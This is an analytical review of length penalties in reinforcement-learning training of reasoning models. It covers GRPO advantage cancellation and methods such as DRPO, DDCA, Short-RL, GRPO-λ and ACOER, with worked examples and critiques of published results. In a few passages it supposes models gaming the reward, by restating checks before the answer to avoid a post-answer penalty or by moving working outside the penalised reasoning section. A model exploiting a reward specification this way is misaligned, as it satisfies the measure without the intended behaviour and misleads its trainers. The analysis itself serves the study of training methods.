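Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 minus 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens, while a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.95, and one of 8,000 tokens earns 0.60. The table shows the GRPO advantages in two groups of eight answers.

| Group | Mean reward | Short correct (0.95) | Long correct (0.60) | Wrong (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
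| Six short correct, one long correct, one wrong | 0.79 | +0.51 | −0.59 | −2.47 |
| One short correct, one long correct, six wrong | 0.19 | +2.18 | +1.17 | −0.56 |

The same answer with the same reward gets a negative advantage in the easy group and a large positive one in the hard group. Write ρ for the pass rate, c for the penalty on one correct answer and c̄ for the average penalty on the group's correct answers. The mean reward is ρ(1 − c̄), so the advantage is negative when

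c − c̄ > (1 − ρ)(1 − c̄)

In the easy group, the long answer's penalty exceeds the average by 0.30, and the right-hand side is 0.11. In the hard group, the excess is 0.175 and the right-hand side is 0.58. Negative advantages for longer-than-average correct answers are unavoidable only at a pass rate of 1, where the right-hand side is zero. Li, Lou and colleagues write that they may also be inevitable when, for example, 15 of 16 answers are correct, but a small enough weight still avoids them in that case.

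A negative advantage isn't obviously harmful here. The model solved the easy problem in 1,000 tokens six times out of eight, and a length penalty is meant to move probability from the long solution to the short one. In the basic form of the algorithm, changing the baseline subtracted from every reward doesn't change the average update, so the sign of one advantage has no special meaning on average. But with few samples, the update could do harm because it makes every token of the long answer less likely, including steps the model may need on harder problems, and some of the lost probability can go to wrong answers that did not appear in the group.

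### When the penalty weight cancels

If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards are 1 − w·f, where f is the length term and w its weight. Their standard deviation is w times that of f, so GRPO gives

A = −w(f − mean(f)) / (w·std(f)) = −(f − mean(f)) / std(f)

and w disappears, as it does in all-wrong groups under a uniform penalty. Take seven correct answers of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,050, with a penalty proportional to length. The short ones get +0.38 and the longer one −2.65, whatever the weight. A group with seven right answers and one wrong one, scored on correctness alone, gets exactly the same advantages. GRPO therefore treats 50 extra tokens as severely as a wrong answer. Adding the smallest penalty takes an all-correct group from no effect on the model to full strength.

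The problem also occurs outside reasoning. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommender models with a reward equal to the share of people who named an item. An item that only one person out of 40 named can get the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One model's training diverged after about 850 steps, though another trained normally with a length control.

Experiments by Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that the cancellation matters in practice. They trained with the Arora–Zanette reward at weights of 0.01 and 0.2. After 800 steps, responses on MATH-500 averaged 1,349 tokens at the lower weight and 1,265 at the higher one, compared with 5,788 for GRPO without a length penalty. Raising the weight twentyfold thus shortened responses by only 6%. But accuracy fell from 76.0% to 60.5%, so the weight still had an effect, presumably through groups with both right and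 wrong answers.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a penalty on the text after the first appearance of the final answer. Their derivation includes ε, the small constant that GRPO software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and the weight cancels only when w·std(f) is much larger than ε. They avoid the cancellation by training only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, but this discards a lot of data late in training. *DLER* reports that all 16 rollouts earned full reward on nearly 40% of problems in the middle and later stages of one run. Shortening is safest on these problems. Leaving out the division, as Arora and Zanette did, avoids the cancellation without discarding them.

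### DRPO: scoring correct answers among themselves

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRPO* that length penalties reduce accuracy, at root, because they can give correct answers negative advantages. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and these are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. With the penalty, their rewards are 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the longest one's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17.

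The example overstates the problem. Its rewards match the Arora–Zanette formula with α = 1, a value the formula doesn't allow. At α = 0.4, the highest value that Arora and Zanette tested, the 4,000-token answer would earn 0.68, above the group mean of 0.40.

Li, Chen and colleagues also applied six published rewards to a group of ten answers, eight of them correct. Each reward gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage. With the Arora–Zanette reward at α = 0.4, the negative advantage was only −0.02, for a correct answer of 6,400 tokens. HAPO, which compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far for that problem, gave negative advantages to six of the eight correct answers. ShorterBetter, which penalises distance from the group's shortest correct answer, gave the 6,400-token answer −2.53 and the two wrong answers −0.35 and −0.28. Here the reward itself is lower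 for a correct answer than for wrong ones, so changing the baseline would not help.

Their alternative, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), never compares a correct answer's length reward with the rewards of wrong answers. Let s be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a response. For each problem, DRPO maximises

Σ qᵢ·sᵢ (over correct answers) − τ·log(mean of exp(s/τ) over wrong answers)

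qᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/(λC)) / Σ exp(−ℓⱼ/(λC)) (sum over correct answers)

where C is the maximum length, and λ and τ are constants. The first term raises the probability of correct answers in proportion to their shares q. The second lowers the probability of wrong answers, with more emphasis on the likelier ones. A separate constraint limits how far the model can move in one step.

The shares come from a small optimisation problem. DRPO looks for the distribution over correct answers that has the highest average length reward, minus λ times its divergence from the model's current distribution. A smaller λ therefore favours short answers more strongly. With C = 8,000, the three correct answers in the example get these shares:

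| λ | 2,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 33% | 5% |

The shares are never negative and do not depend on how many answers are wrong. But a share of 5% reinforces the long answer very little, and the target distribution gives that answer less probability than it has now. DRPO also moves the model away from long correct answers, but it does so by reinforcing shorter ones more.

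Li, Chen and colleagues trained three models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for up to 1,000 steps, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens in both training and testing. The table gives average accuracy and length over GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME, at each method's best trade-off.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora–Zanette reward | 56.7%, 2,531 | 69.2%, 2,649 | 61.9%, 2,249 |
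| Xiang and colleagues' penalty | 60.6%, 3,494 | 67.9%, 2,170 | 63.7%, 2,358 |
| HAPO | 53.4%, 1,791 | 59.6%, 1,717 | 59.5%, 1,981 |
| DRPO | 62.4%, 1,527 | 71.4%, 1,502 | 69.0%, 1,758 |

DRPO has the highest accuracy and the shortest responses at every model size. On GSM8K, it cut the smallest model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lowered accuracy by 1.1%. On logic puzzles, it cut them from 2,095 tokens to 1,400 with no loss of accuracy.

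The results on AIME are less clear. Li, Chen and colleagues compare each method with the same method without a length reward. The score is the fraction of tokens saved, plus three times the fraction of accuracy gained or minus ten times the fraction lost. On AIME, DRPO's best score was lower than HAPO's for the smallest model (−0.14 against 0.20) and the Arora–Zanette reward's for the largest (0.09 against 0.39).

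The comparison is also confounded because DRPO builds on DisCO, an earlier method whose objective and limit on each update differ from GRPO's. Comparing each method with its own penalty-free version removes some of this difference, but length rewards may still harm DisCO less than GRPO.

The same experiments contain further evidence of cancellation. Li, Chen and colleagues ran Xiang and colleagues' penalty with weights as low as one billionth per token, so that 1,000 extra tokens lower the reward by a millionth of what a correct answer adds. Yet at that weight the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 on GSM8K, which it could hardly have reached without much shorter responses. A penalty this small could matter only in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, where the division magnifies it.

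### DDCA and the claim about low baselines

Peng and colleagues also score length among correct answers only, but for a different reason. Their method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), keeps two separate leave-one-out advantages and combines them:

A = A(correctness) − β·ρ·(σ(z) − average σ(z) of the other correct answers)

As in the Arora–Zanette reward, z is the length standardised over correct answers and σ is the sigmoid. Wrong answers have no length term. The pass rate ρ weakens the length term on hard problems, so with two correct answers out of eight, the term has a quarter of its full strength. The method does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so β does not cancel.

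Peng and colleagues argue that wrong answers, which earn 0, lower the group's baseline and cause the trainer to over-penalise correct ones. For a linear penalty of γ per token and an average correct length of L̄, they derive

A = (1 − ρ) − γ(ℓ − ρL̄)

They object that this compares ℓ with ρL̄, which is smaller than the true average L̄. That is true of the length term alone, but the whole expression can also be written as

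A = (1 − ρ)(1 − γL̄) − γ(ℓ − L̄)

The comparison here is with L̄ after all, and each correct answer also gets a bonus that grows with the share of wrong answers, as long as the average penalty is below 1. A correct answer can more easily score above a low baseline, so the claim has the effect backwards. In the two groups of eight, the long correct answer scores 0.19 below the mean when one answer is wrong and 0.41 above it when six are wrong.

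They are right on the narrower point that mixing lowers the bonus for each correct answer, from 1 − ρ with separate scoring to (1 − ρ)(1 − γL̄). The reduction is 0.01 in the easy group and 0.17 in the hard one. But it is the same for short and long correct answers, so it narrows the gap between right and wrong without adding pressure to shorten. Separate scoring would also barely help the long answer in the easy group, which would still be 0.175 below zero. DDCA can also give such an answer a negative advantage. In a group with six equally short correct answers, one longer correct answer and one wrong answer, the longer one's advantage is just above zero at β = 0.2 or 0.3 and below zero at 0.5, all values that Peng and colleagues tested.

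Their ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model also goes against the claim:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DDCA | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| Length scored over the whole group | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |
| No scaling by pass rate | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |

Scoring over the whole group made responses longer, when it should have made them shorter if wrong answers exaggerated the penalty. Peng and colleagues explain this result by saying that the lower baseline weakens the efficiency signal, which is the reverse of their original account. Separate scoring mainly reduced token use. Scaling by pass rate did more for accuracy on hard problems, where it added 4.6 points, or about 22 correct answers out of 480.

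Compared with leave-one-out training without a length penalty, the full method cut average length over four tests from 6,061 tokens to 4,908, and accuracy went from 68.1% to 68.5%.

### SmartThinker's limit on the weight

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, keep GRPO and its shared baseline but choose a new weight for every group, so that no correct answer falls below the mean. Let e be the number of tokens by which a correct answer exceeds a target length. For wrong answers and for correct ones within the target, e is zero. The reward is r − λe, and the group's mean is ρ − λē, where ē is the average of e over all the rollouts. A correct answer's advantage is not negative if

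1 − λe ≥ ρ − λē, which means λ(e − ē) ≤ 1 − ρ

The condition is strictest for the longest correct answer, so the highest allowed weight is

λ_max = (1 − ρ) / (e_max − ē)

With a target of 1,000 tokens, the easy group of eight has e_max = 7,000 and ē = 875. The limit is 0.125/6,125 per token, or about 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, which is less than half the 0.05 used earlier. At that limit, the long correct answer earns 0.857, equal to the group's mean.

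Hu and colleagues always set the weight at this limit, so whenever a correct answer exceeds the target, the longest correct answer gets an advantage of exactly zero, even on hard problems. In the group with six wrong answers, the limit rises to 0.12 per 1,000 tokens, and the long correct answer's reward is only 0.14. The model learns nothing from this answer, although it is one of only two correct ones. At the fixed rate of 0.05, training would have reinforced it strongly.

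The target length is supposed to prevent this. It estimates the length at which an answer is most likely to be correct, by fitting one bell curve to the lengths of all the responses (mean μ₁, variance v₁) and another to those of the correct ones (μ₂, v₂):

target = (v₁μ₂ − v₂μ₁) / (v₁ − v₂)

If correct answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, the target length rises and the penalty applies to fewer correct answers. But the estimate is unreliable with only two or three correct answers, and the formula works only if v₁ is larger than v₂. When v₂ is larger, the target drops to the length of the shortest response in the group.

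The limit is zero at a pass rate of 1, so the method puts no pressure on length for problems the model always solves. Any shortening on those problems must carry over from other problems.

SmartThinker cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response length on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 (an easier competition) from 8,463 tokens to 5,382, while accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.5%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, length fell from 9,980 tokens to 5,169 and accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%. With a fixed weight, the smaller model reached 57.5% accuracy at 3,644 tokens. That run also shortened responses much more, so its lower accuracy does not show that negative advantages were the cause.

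ThinkPrune, which simply trains under a token cap, did nearly as well in the same comparison, with 61.0% accuracy at 4,802 tokens. Its training data differed, but the result suggests that it may not be necessary to control advantages carefully.

### DLER's case for repairing the optimiser

*DLER* makes that argument directly. Under its length cap, set at 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,001 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong one. If training against long correct answers were the root cause of lost accuracy, this rule should be among the worst. *DLER* instead attributes the losses to the optimisation method and makes three changes to it:

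- The trainer still subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch. With GRPO's usual division, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. With the batch-wide one, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher at a similar length.
- GRPO ignores a token's contribution once its probability has risen by more than a set ratio in an update, which is known as clipping. The tokens this affected were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open new lines of reasoning. *DLER* raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%.
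- The trainer discards groups in which every rollout earns 0 or every rollout earns 1, and draws new ones until the batch is full. Early in training, nearly half the problems had no rewarded rollout.

With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average length over five tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 55.6%, compared with 55.4% before training, and it improved on the other four tests. *DLER* then used the same recipe with three more elaborate length penalties. These traded accuracy against length, but none gave a better combination of the two than the cap.

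The explanations for these changes are weaker than the results. *DLER* tries to prove that noisier rewards make GRPO's advantages more biased, but one step treats the reciprocal of the standard deviation as if it grew with the noise, when it shrinks. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard problems whether or not it divides by the standard deviation, so changing the divisor would not remove that bias. Under a plain cap, every answer in an all-correct group earns 1 and has zero advantage, so these groups cannot teach the model to be too brief, contrary to what *DLER* says. Discarding them probably helps because it makes room for groups whose advantages are not all zero.

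Outside test results differ on how fully accuracy recovers. Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter DLER model had the best accuracy on all five tests, but they limited all models to 8,192 tokens, which handicaps the original model because it often needs more. Li, Lou and colleagues allowed longer responses and found that DLER scored 49.5% on AIME 2024 and 35.6% on AIME 2025, below the original model's 52.4% and 39.4%. Their own GRPO run without a length penalty reached 57.1% and 44.7%. Reinforcement learning alone can raise accuracy, so a model trained with a cap may match the original and still be less accurate than it would have been without the cap.

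### Telling the two explanations apart

Neither team ran an experiment that would decide between their explanations. DRPO changes the optimiser along with the scoring, and *DLER* never tries scoring correct answers separately. A direct test would train with the same graded penalty under both ordinary GRPO and the *DLER* recipe. For each optimiser, one run would leave the advantages unchanged and another would raise any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Raising these advantages also weakens the pressure to shorten responses, so the trainer would have to adjust the penalty weights until the runs produced responses of similar length, and then test the models with a generous token limit. If DRPO's diagnosis is right, the change should recover accuracy under both optimisers, but if *DLER* is right, it should make little difference under the *DLER* recipe.

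In DDCA's ablation, removing the scaling by pass rate hardly changes the length penalty when seven of eight answers are correct, but makes it four times as strong when two are. At the weights that Peng and colleagues tested, long correct answers in a group with two successes keep a positive advantage even without the scaling. Yet removing it lowered the AIME score by 4.6 points. This is one comparison on 30 problems, but it suggests that a length penalty can lower accuracy on hard problems without making the advantage of any correct answer to them negative.

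## Short-RL: penalising length only while accuracy holds

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 without a length penalty at first, then switched the penalty on and left it on. In Short-RL, accuracy decides batch by batch whether length counts. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, describe the method, which they first released in May 2025. Short-RL penalises a response only if three conditions hold:

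- the response is correct
- it is clearly longer than the shortest correct response to the same problem
- accuracy on the current batch is close to the best so far.

### The collapse that prompted it

Yuan and colleagues first tried the Kimi k1.5 length reward, which favours short correct answers and penalises long answers whether right or wrong. They applied it from the first training step to Qwen2.5-7B, which had not previously been trained as a reasoning model. The task was logic puzzles about groups of two to eight people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. Responses quickly became very short, the reasoning became less varied, and accuracy became unstable or fell.

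The paper gives two reasons. Penalising long wrong answers discourages the exploratory attempts the model would learn from, and pressure to be brief competes with learning to solve the puzzles at all. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation cannot be the cause, because these runs used REINFORCE++, which rescales advantages over the whole batch.

The failure supports Moonshot's decision to delay the penalty. When Yuan and colleagues trained on correctness first and added the Kimi reward in a second stage, accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% without that reward, and final responses averaged 763 tokens instead of 2,632. They object to the compute this two-stage version requires, since the first stage still generates all the long rollouts.

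### The formula

Short-RL adds a length term b to the task reward:

R = R_task + α·b

For wrong answers, b is 0. For correct answers, while the accuracy condition holds,

- b = 0.5 if ℓ ≤ shortest + τ
- b = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) / (longest − shortest) otherwise

The shortest and longest lengths come only from the group's correct responses, and τ is the tolerance in tokens. When the accuracy condition fails, b is 0 for every response.

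In the mathematics runs, α was 1 and the task reward was 3 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −3 for a response in the wrong format. With a tolerance of 100 tokens, a group might look like this:

| Response | b | Reward, penalty on | Reward, penalty off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Correct, 1,080 tokens | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Correct, 1,400 tokens | 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
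| Correct, 1,800 tokens | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Wrong, 2,500 tokens | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The shortest correct answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one, and the longest correct answer scores 3 points more. A short attempt therefore scores higher on average than a long one only if it is more than three quarters as likely to succeed. In the earlier hard-problem example, a guess was only a quarter as likely to succeed, so guessing would score lower on average.

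The tolerance also limits a problem with GRPO, which the mathematics runs did use. If every answer in a group is correct and within 100 tokens of the shortest, all earn the same reward and the group exerts no pressure on length. But the reward drops abruptly at the edge of the tolerance. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens both get 0.5. If the second had 1,101 tokens, it would get −0.5, because it would be outside the tolerance and also the longest.

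### When the penalty is on

The third condition is

batch accuracy ≥ best batch accuracy so far − tolerance

with a tolerance of 5 percentage points in most runs. Suppose accuracy in the first six batches goes as follows:

| Batch | Accuracy | Best so far | Accuracy needed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 15% | on |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 21% | on |
| 3 | 31% | 31% | 26% | on |
| 4 | 24% | 31% | 26% | off |
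| 5 | 28% | 31% | 26% | on |
| 6 | 33% | 33% | 28% | on |

While accuracy rises, every batch sets a new record, so the penalty stays on even if accuracy is only 20%. It turns off only after accuracy drops. The formula does not test how accurate the model is or whether its accuracy has settled, although the paper describes the penalty as starting once the model has become reliably correct.

Yet Yuan and colleagues report that the penalty was often off early in training and on more often later. Noise in batch accuracy can explain this. Each batch in the logic runs had 64 responses, eight for each of eight problems. If a model's true accuracy stays at 50% and the responses are independent, batch accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 6 points. After 100 batches, the best is likely to have reached about 66% by chance, and only about one batch in twenty then comes within 5 points of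 it. At a true accuracy of 98%, chance can add at most 2 points, and about 96% of batches come within 5 points of the best. The penalty can therefore come on late because batch accuracy becomes less noisy near 100%, even though the rule includes no test of competence.

With larger batches, this accidental delay mostly disappears. The DeepScaleR runs, described below, used 128 problems per batch, which cuts the noise to a quarter. In those runs, the condition serves mainly to remove the length penalty after accuracy has fallen. The penalty stays on if accuracy has fallen by less than 5 points, however long the loss lasts.

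### Results and baselines

Yuan and colleagues tested Short-RL on the logic puzzles and in three published training set-ups for mathematics. In the DeepScaleR set-up, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the table, training length is the average response length over all training steps, which reflects how much compute the rollouts used, and final length is the response length of the finished model.

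| Method | Logic: accuracy | Logic: training / final length | DeepScaleR: accuracy | DeepScaleR: training / final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79% | 1,477 / 2,632 | 47.2% | 2,523 / 3,072 |
| Kimi reward in a second stage | 82% | 1,477 / 763 | 46.8% | 2,523 / 1,678 |
| Arora–Zanette reward | 68% | 772 / 843 | 35.5% | 1,517 / 1,537 |
| ThinkPrune (token cap) | 76% | 832 / 793 | 45.8% | 1,589 / 1,621 |
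| Short-RL | 93% | 889 / 535 | 48.0% | 1,692 / 1,700 |

For the two-stage Kimi runs, the training length covers only the first stage, so it understates their full cost.

Better reasoning may not account for all of Short-RL's 14-point gain on logic puzzles. Without a length reward, the model solved 88% of the four-person puzzles but only 82% of the two-person ones, which should be easier. Its responses averaged 2,632 tokens under a limit of 4,096, so some probably hit the limit. Short-RL would prevent that just by shortening responses. On two mathematics contests outside the training material, its gains were 2.4 points and 1 point.

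The DeepScaleR gain of 0.8 points is too small to count as an improvement, since about 0.7 of it comes from solving one more of the 30 AIME problems. The saving in tokens is clearer, at 33% of training length. Short-RL also saved tokens in the other two mathematics set-ups. It saved 11% in Open-Reasoner-Zero, where accuracy went from 43.0% to 42.9%, and 21% in SimpleRL-Reason, where accuracy went from 42.2% to 43.9%. Solving two more AIME problems accounts for most of the SimpleRL-Reason rise.

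The Arora–Zanette baseline is probably weaker than the method Arora and Zanette proposed. With a weight of 0.1 in the DeepScaleR set-up, MATH-500 accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 81.4% without a length reward. Arora and Zanette lost less than two points at that weight, but they trained a larger model and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Which condition matters

In an ablation, Yuan and colleagues added the conditions one at a time and tracked accuracy on five-person puzzles. Restricting the length term to correct answers alone prevented the worst of the collapse. The length tolerance and the accuracy condition each made training steadier, and the full method reached the highest accuracy.

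However, the first step both exempted wrong answers from the penalty and stopped their lengths from setting the scale for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues did not try the accuracy condition with the original Kimi formula, so their experiment does not show whether that condition alone would have prevented the collapse.

They also varied the two tolerances. With a length tolerance of zero, responses were shortest but accuracy fell, while values from 100 to 300 tokens gave similar accuracy. Raising the accuracy tolerance made the penalty apply more often, until at 100 points it was always on. This shortened responses but could reduce accuracy, so the accuracy condition has some benefit, at least on these puzzles.

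### Deciding problem by problem

Short-RL uses the accuracy of the whole batch to decide whether to penalise length. If that accuracy is high enough, the penalty applies even to a hard problem that only two of eight rollouts solved, and the longer correct rollout can receive a full point less reward than the shorter one.

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, instead decide for each problem whether to penalise length. Their method, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in a batch by pass rate. Responses in the top 20% of groups receive the Arora–Zanette reward with a weight of 0.2, and the rest receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 128 problems per batch, the penalty applies to about 26 of them.

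They trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba reasoning model, on problems it had solved in two to six of eight attempts. The table gives averages over five mathematics and science tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 82.3% | 98% |
| Penalty on every group, stopped early | 81.9% | 55% |
| Penalty on every group, full run | 68.5% | 10% |
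| GRPO-λ, full run | 83.4% | 53% |

With the penalty applied to every group, accuracy started to fall after about 40 steps. By the end of the run, AIME 2024 responses had shrunk from 15,326 tokens to 2,037, and accuracy had fallen from 74.1% to 32.1%. This penalty applied only to correct answers, so exempting wrong ones does not by itself prevent collapse. GRPO-λ was still stable after 100 steps.

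The headline result, 1.48 points more accuracy with 47.3% fewer tokens, combines two comparisons. The accuracy gain is over the run that stopped early, and the token saving is relative to the untrained model. GRPO-λ shortened responses only slightly more than the early-stopped run did, so a trainer who watches accuracy and stops in time gets most of the benefit.

It is also unclear whether pass rate is what makes GRPO-λ stable. The method removes length pressure from 80% of groups, which might be enough whichever groups they were. A run that penalised a random 20% would test this. The groups with the highest pass rates are also the most likely to be all correct, and in all-correct groups, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty weight. Because the method ranks groups against each other, it would still penalise the top fifth even if the model deteriorated until its best groups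 were right only 30% of the time.

Toggle, which the Kimi Team introduced with Kimi K2.5, uses a fixed threshold instead. In its phases with token budgets, a correct answer over budget earns nothing once the group's pass rate reaches that threshold. If shortening answers lowers a problem's pass rate below the threshold, the budget stops applying to that problem. Toggle's update subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the magnification that affects GRPO-λ.

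The threshold also creates an odd jump in reward. Suppose the threshold is 50% and three answers in a group of eight are correct, all over budget. Each of the three earns 1. If a fourth answer is also correct and over budget, the pass rate reaches 50% and all four earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. The phase without budgets fixes this, because all four then earn 1 again.

That phase is also Toggle's main advantage over Short-RL and GRPO-λ, because it keeps training the model with the full token limit. Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort.

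### Penalising only what follows the answer

A rule can also be selective about which tokens it penalises. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a paper from Amazon and Universitat Pompeu Fabra, penalise only the text after the correct answer first appears:

R = r − λ·(tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens)

The penalty applies only if the final answer is correct, and λ is 1. Ignoring the format term in the full reward, a correct 4,000-token response earns 0.25 if the answer first appears after 1,000 tokens and 0.75 if it first appears after 3,000. A long search therefore doesn't lower the reward, and neither does correcting an earlier mistake.

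Checking an answer that was already right lowers the reward, and the model cannot determine in advance whether its first answer is right. Suppose the first answer is right 90% of the time, and a check takes up a quarter of the response, fixes half of the wrong answers and never spoils a right one. Checking then raises accuracy from 90% to 95% but lowers the average reward from 0.90 to about 0.73. With the other assumptions unchanged, checking raises the average reward only when the first answer is right less than two thirds of the time.

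The model could also bring the penalty to zero without shortening its response, by doing the same check before it writes the answer down. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that correct answers appeared fewer times in each response after training, which they interpret as less repeated checking. Fewer appearances could also mean that the model was stating its answer later, but responses became shorter overall, so postponing the answer cannot be the main effect.

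Training Qwen3-8B with this reward for 50 steps cut its average length over seven tests from 8,295 tokens to 6,303, while accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.8%. The full recipe first fine-tunes the model on its own shortest correct solutions, and it reached 69.0% accuracy at 6,344 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the full recipe reduced length more, from 7,294 tokens to 4,280, but accuracy also fell further, from 74.8% to 72.1%. The team observed that trained models confirmed answers by a second method less often, and suggested that this may affect performance.

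Rakotonirina and colleagues also rank their method above a Kimi-style length reward. The score they use counts a correct answer only if it is shorter than a threshold, then averages over thresholds. Such a score cannot exceed plain accuracy, but the untrained model's published score is 71.6 and its accuracy is 69.9%, so the ranking is hard to rely on.

### Letting accuracy choose the direction

Short-RL, GRPO-λ and Toggle are all based on the assumption that shorter is better once the model does well enough. *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026) tests this assumption on each question. Its method, CARE, compares the accuracy of the shorter eight and the longer eight of a question's 16 rollouts, then rewards or penalises length based on the result.

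Although the term treats right and wrong answers alike, it avoids the worst case for a uniform penalty. When all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are correct, the two halves are equally accurate and length has no effect. The term therefore never penalises length in the groups where GRPO would magnify a small penalty. On the earlier hard problem, with eight guesses and eight long attempts in each group, CARE would reward length in about 70% of groups and penalise it in about 8%.

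However, the comparison is noisy, and a difference of one correct answer is enough to apply the term at full strength. If both halves have a true accuracy of 50%, their measured accuracies still differ by chance about 80% of the time. When the researchers recomputed the direction from a random eight of the 16 rollouts, it matched the original in about three quarters of the cases where the original was not a tie. With four rollouts, it matched in only half. A version that scaled the term by the size of the accuracy difference, which seems the natural remedy, had lower average accuracy and longer responses at all three model sizes tested.

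CARE raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its responses from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Ordinary GRPO, which has no length term, reached 54.8% at 7,767 tokens, so it accounts for about four fifths of the shortening. All of these runs limited training responses to 6,144 tokens, and that limit itself discourages long responses.

The same paper measured how accuracy varies with length before any training. On questions that the models solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer and was lower for shorter and longer answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. The researchers conclude that length control should concentrate on the middle group. For a trainer who mainly wants to save tokens, however, the evidence favours shortening answers to the easy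 questions, where doing so reduces accuracy least. GRPO-λ and Toggle select those questions.

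## ACOER: a controlled test of penalising wrong answers

Most of the experiments so far changed the reward along with something else, such as the token limit or the optimiser. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues published a comparison that varied only the reward. They concluded that a continuous length term on wrong answers leads to collapse, however small its weight. They also proposed the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), which applies the length term only to correct answers, and models trained with it kept their accuracy. However, most of their runs did not test the claim about wrong answers.

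### One model under many rewards

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba reasoning model, with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. Several of the rewards follow one template, in which L is the limit and β is the weight of the length term on wrong answers:

- correct answer: R = 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L)
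- wrong answer: R = −β(1 − ℓ/L)

Setting β to zero gives a correct-only penalty, which the team ran with two random seeds to see how much the results depended on chance. The uniform penalty is r − 0.3ℓ/L. Two other rewards adapt published methods. One replaces GRPO-LEAD's standardised length with length as a fraction of the limit, so a correct answer gets e^(−ℓ/L) and a wrong one gets −1. The other, labelled ReCut, gives 1/ℓ for a correct answer and −1/ℓ for a wrong one. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500.

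| Reward | Step 400 | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| Correctness only | | 88.8%, 4,091 (step 1,000) |
| Uniform penalty | 86.8%, 3,279 | 68.0%, 561 |
| Correct-only, one seed | 88.6%, 4,678 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| Correct-only, other seed | 87.8%, 2,778 | 59.6%, 591 |
| Wrong-answer weight 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.8%, 901 |
| Wrong-answer weight 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 61.8%, 991 |
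| Wrong-answer weight 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 66.2%, 1,453 |
| GRPO-LEAD, altered | 88.8%, 4,718 (step 200) | 55.8%, 1,005 |
| ReCut | 87.6%, 2,487 | 65.6%, 943 |
| ACOER | | 88.4%, 2,134 |

Training on correctness alone shortened responses by 26%, so about two fifths of ACOER's reduction did not require a length reward. The runs that later collapsed were still performing well a third of the way through training. By step 400, ReCut had cut tokens by 55% and lost 1.2 points. Stopping there would have given most of ACOER's benefit.

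The team counts a run as collapsed when the average reasoning on MATH-500 falls below 500 tokens and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. Yet the run with a weight of 0.10 ended with an average of 1,453 tokens per response. If that run met the criterion, at least 950 of those tokens were outside the reasoning section, where the length term does not count them. The model may have moved its working into the final response.

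This explanation also fits the finding that, in collapsing runs, all 16 rollouts received the same reward in more than half of the groups about 200 steps before accuracy fell. When the reward varies with reasoning length, correct answers rarely earn the same amount unless their reasoning sections are equally long, for example because they are all empty. An accuracy of 60% or more on MATH-500 is far too high for blind guessing, so these models were probably still solving problems, but with much less work.

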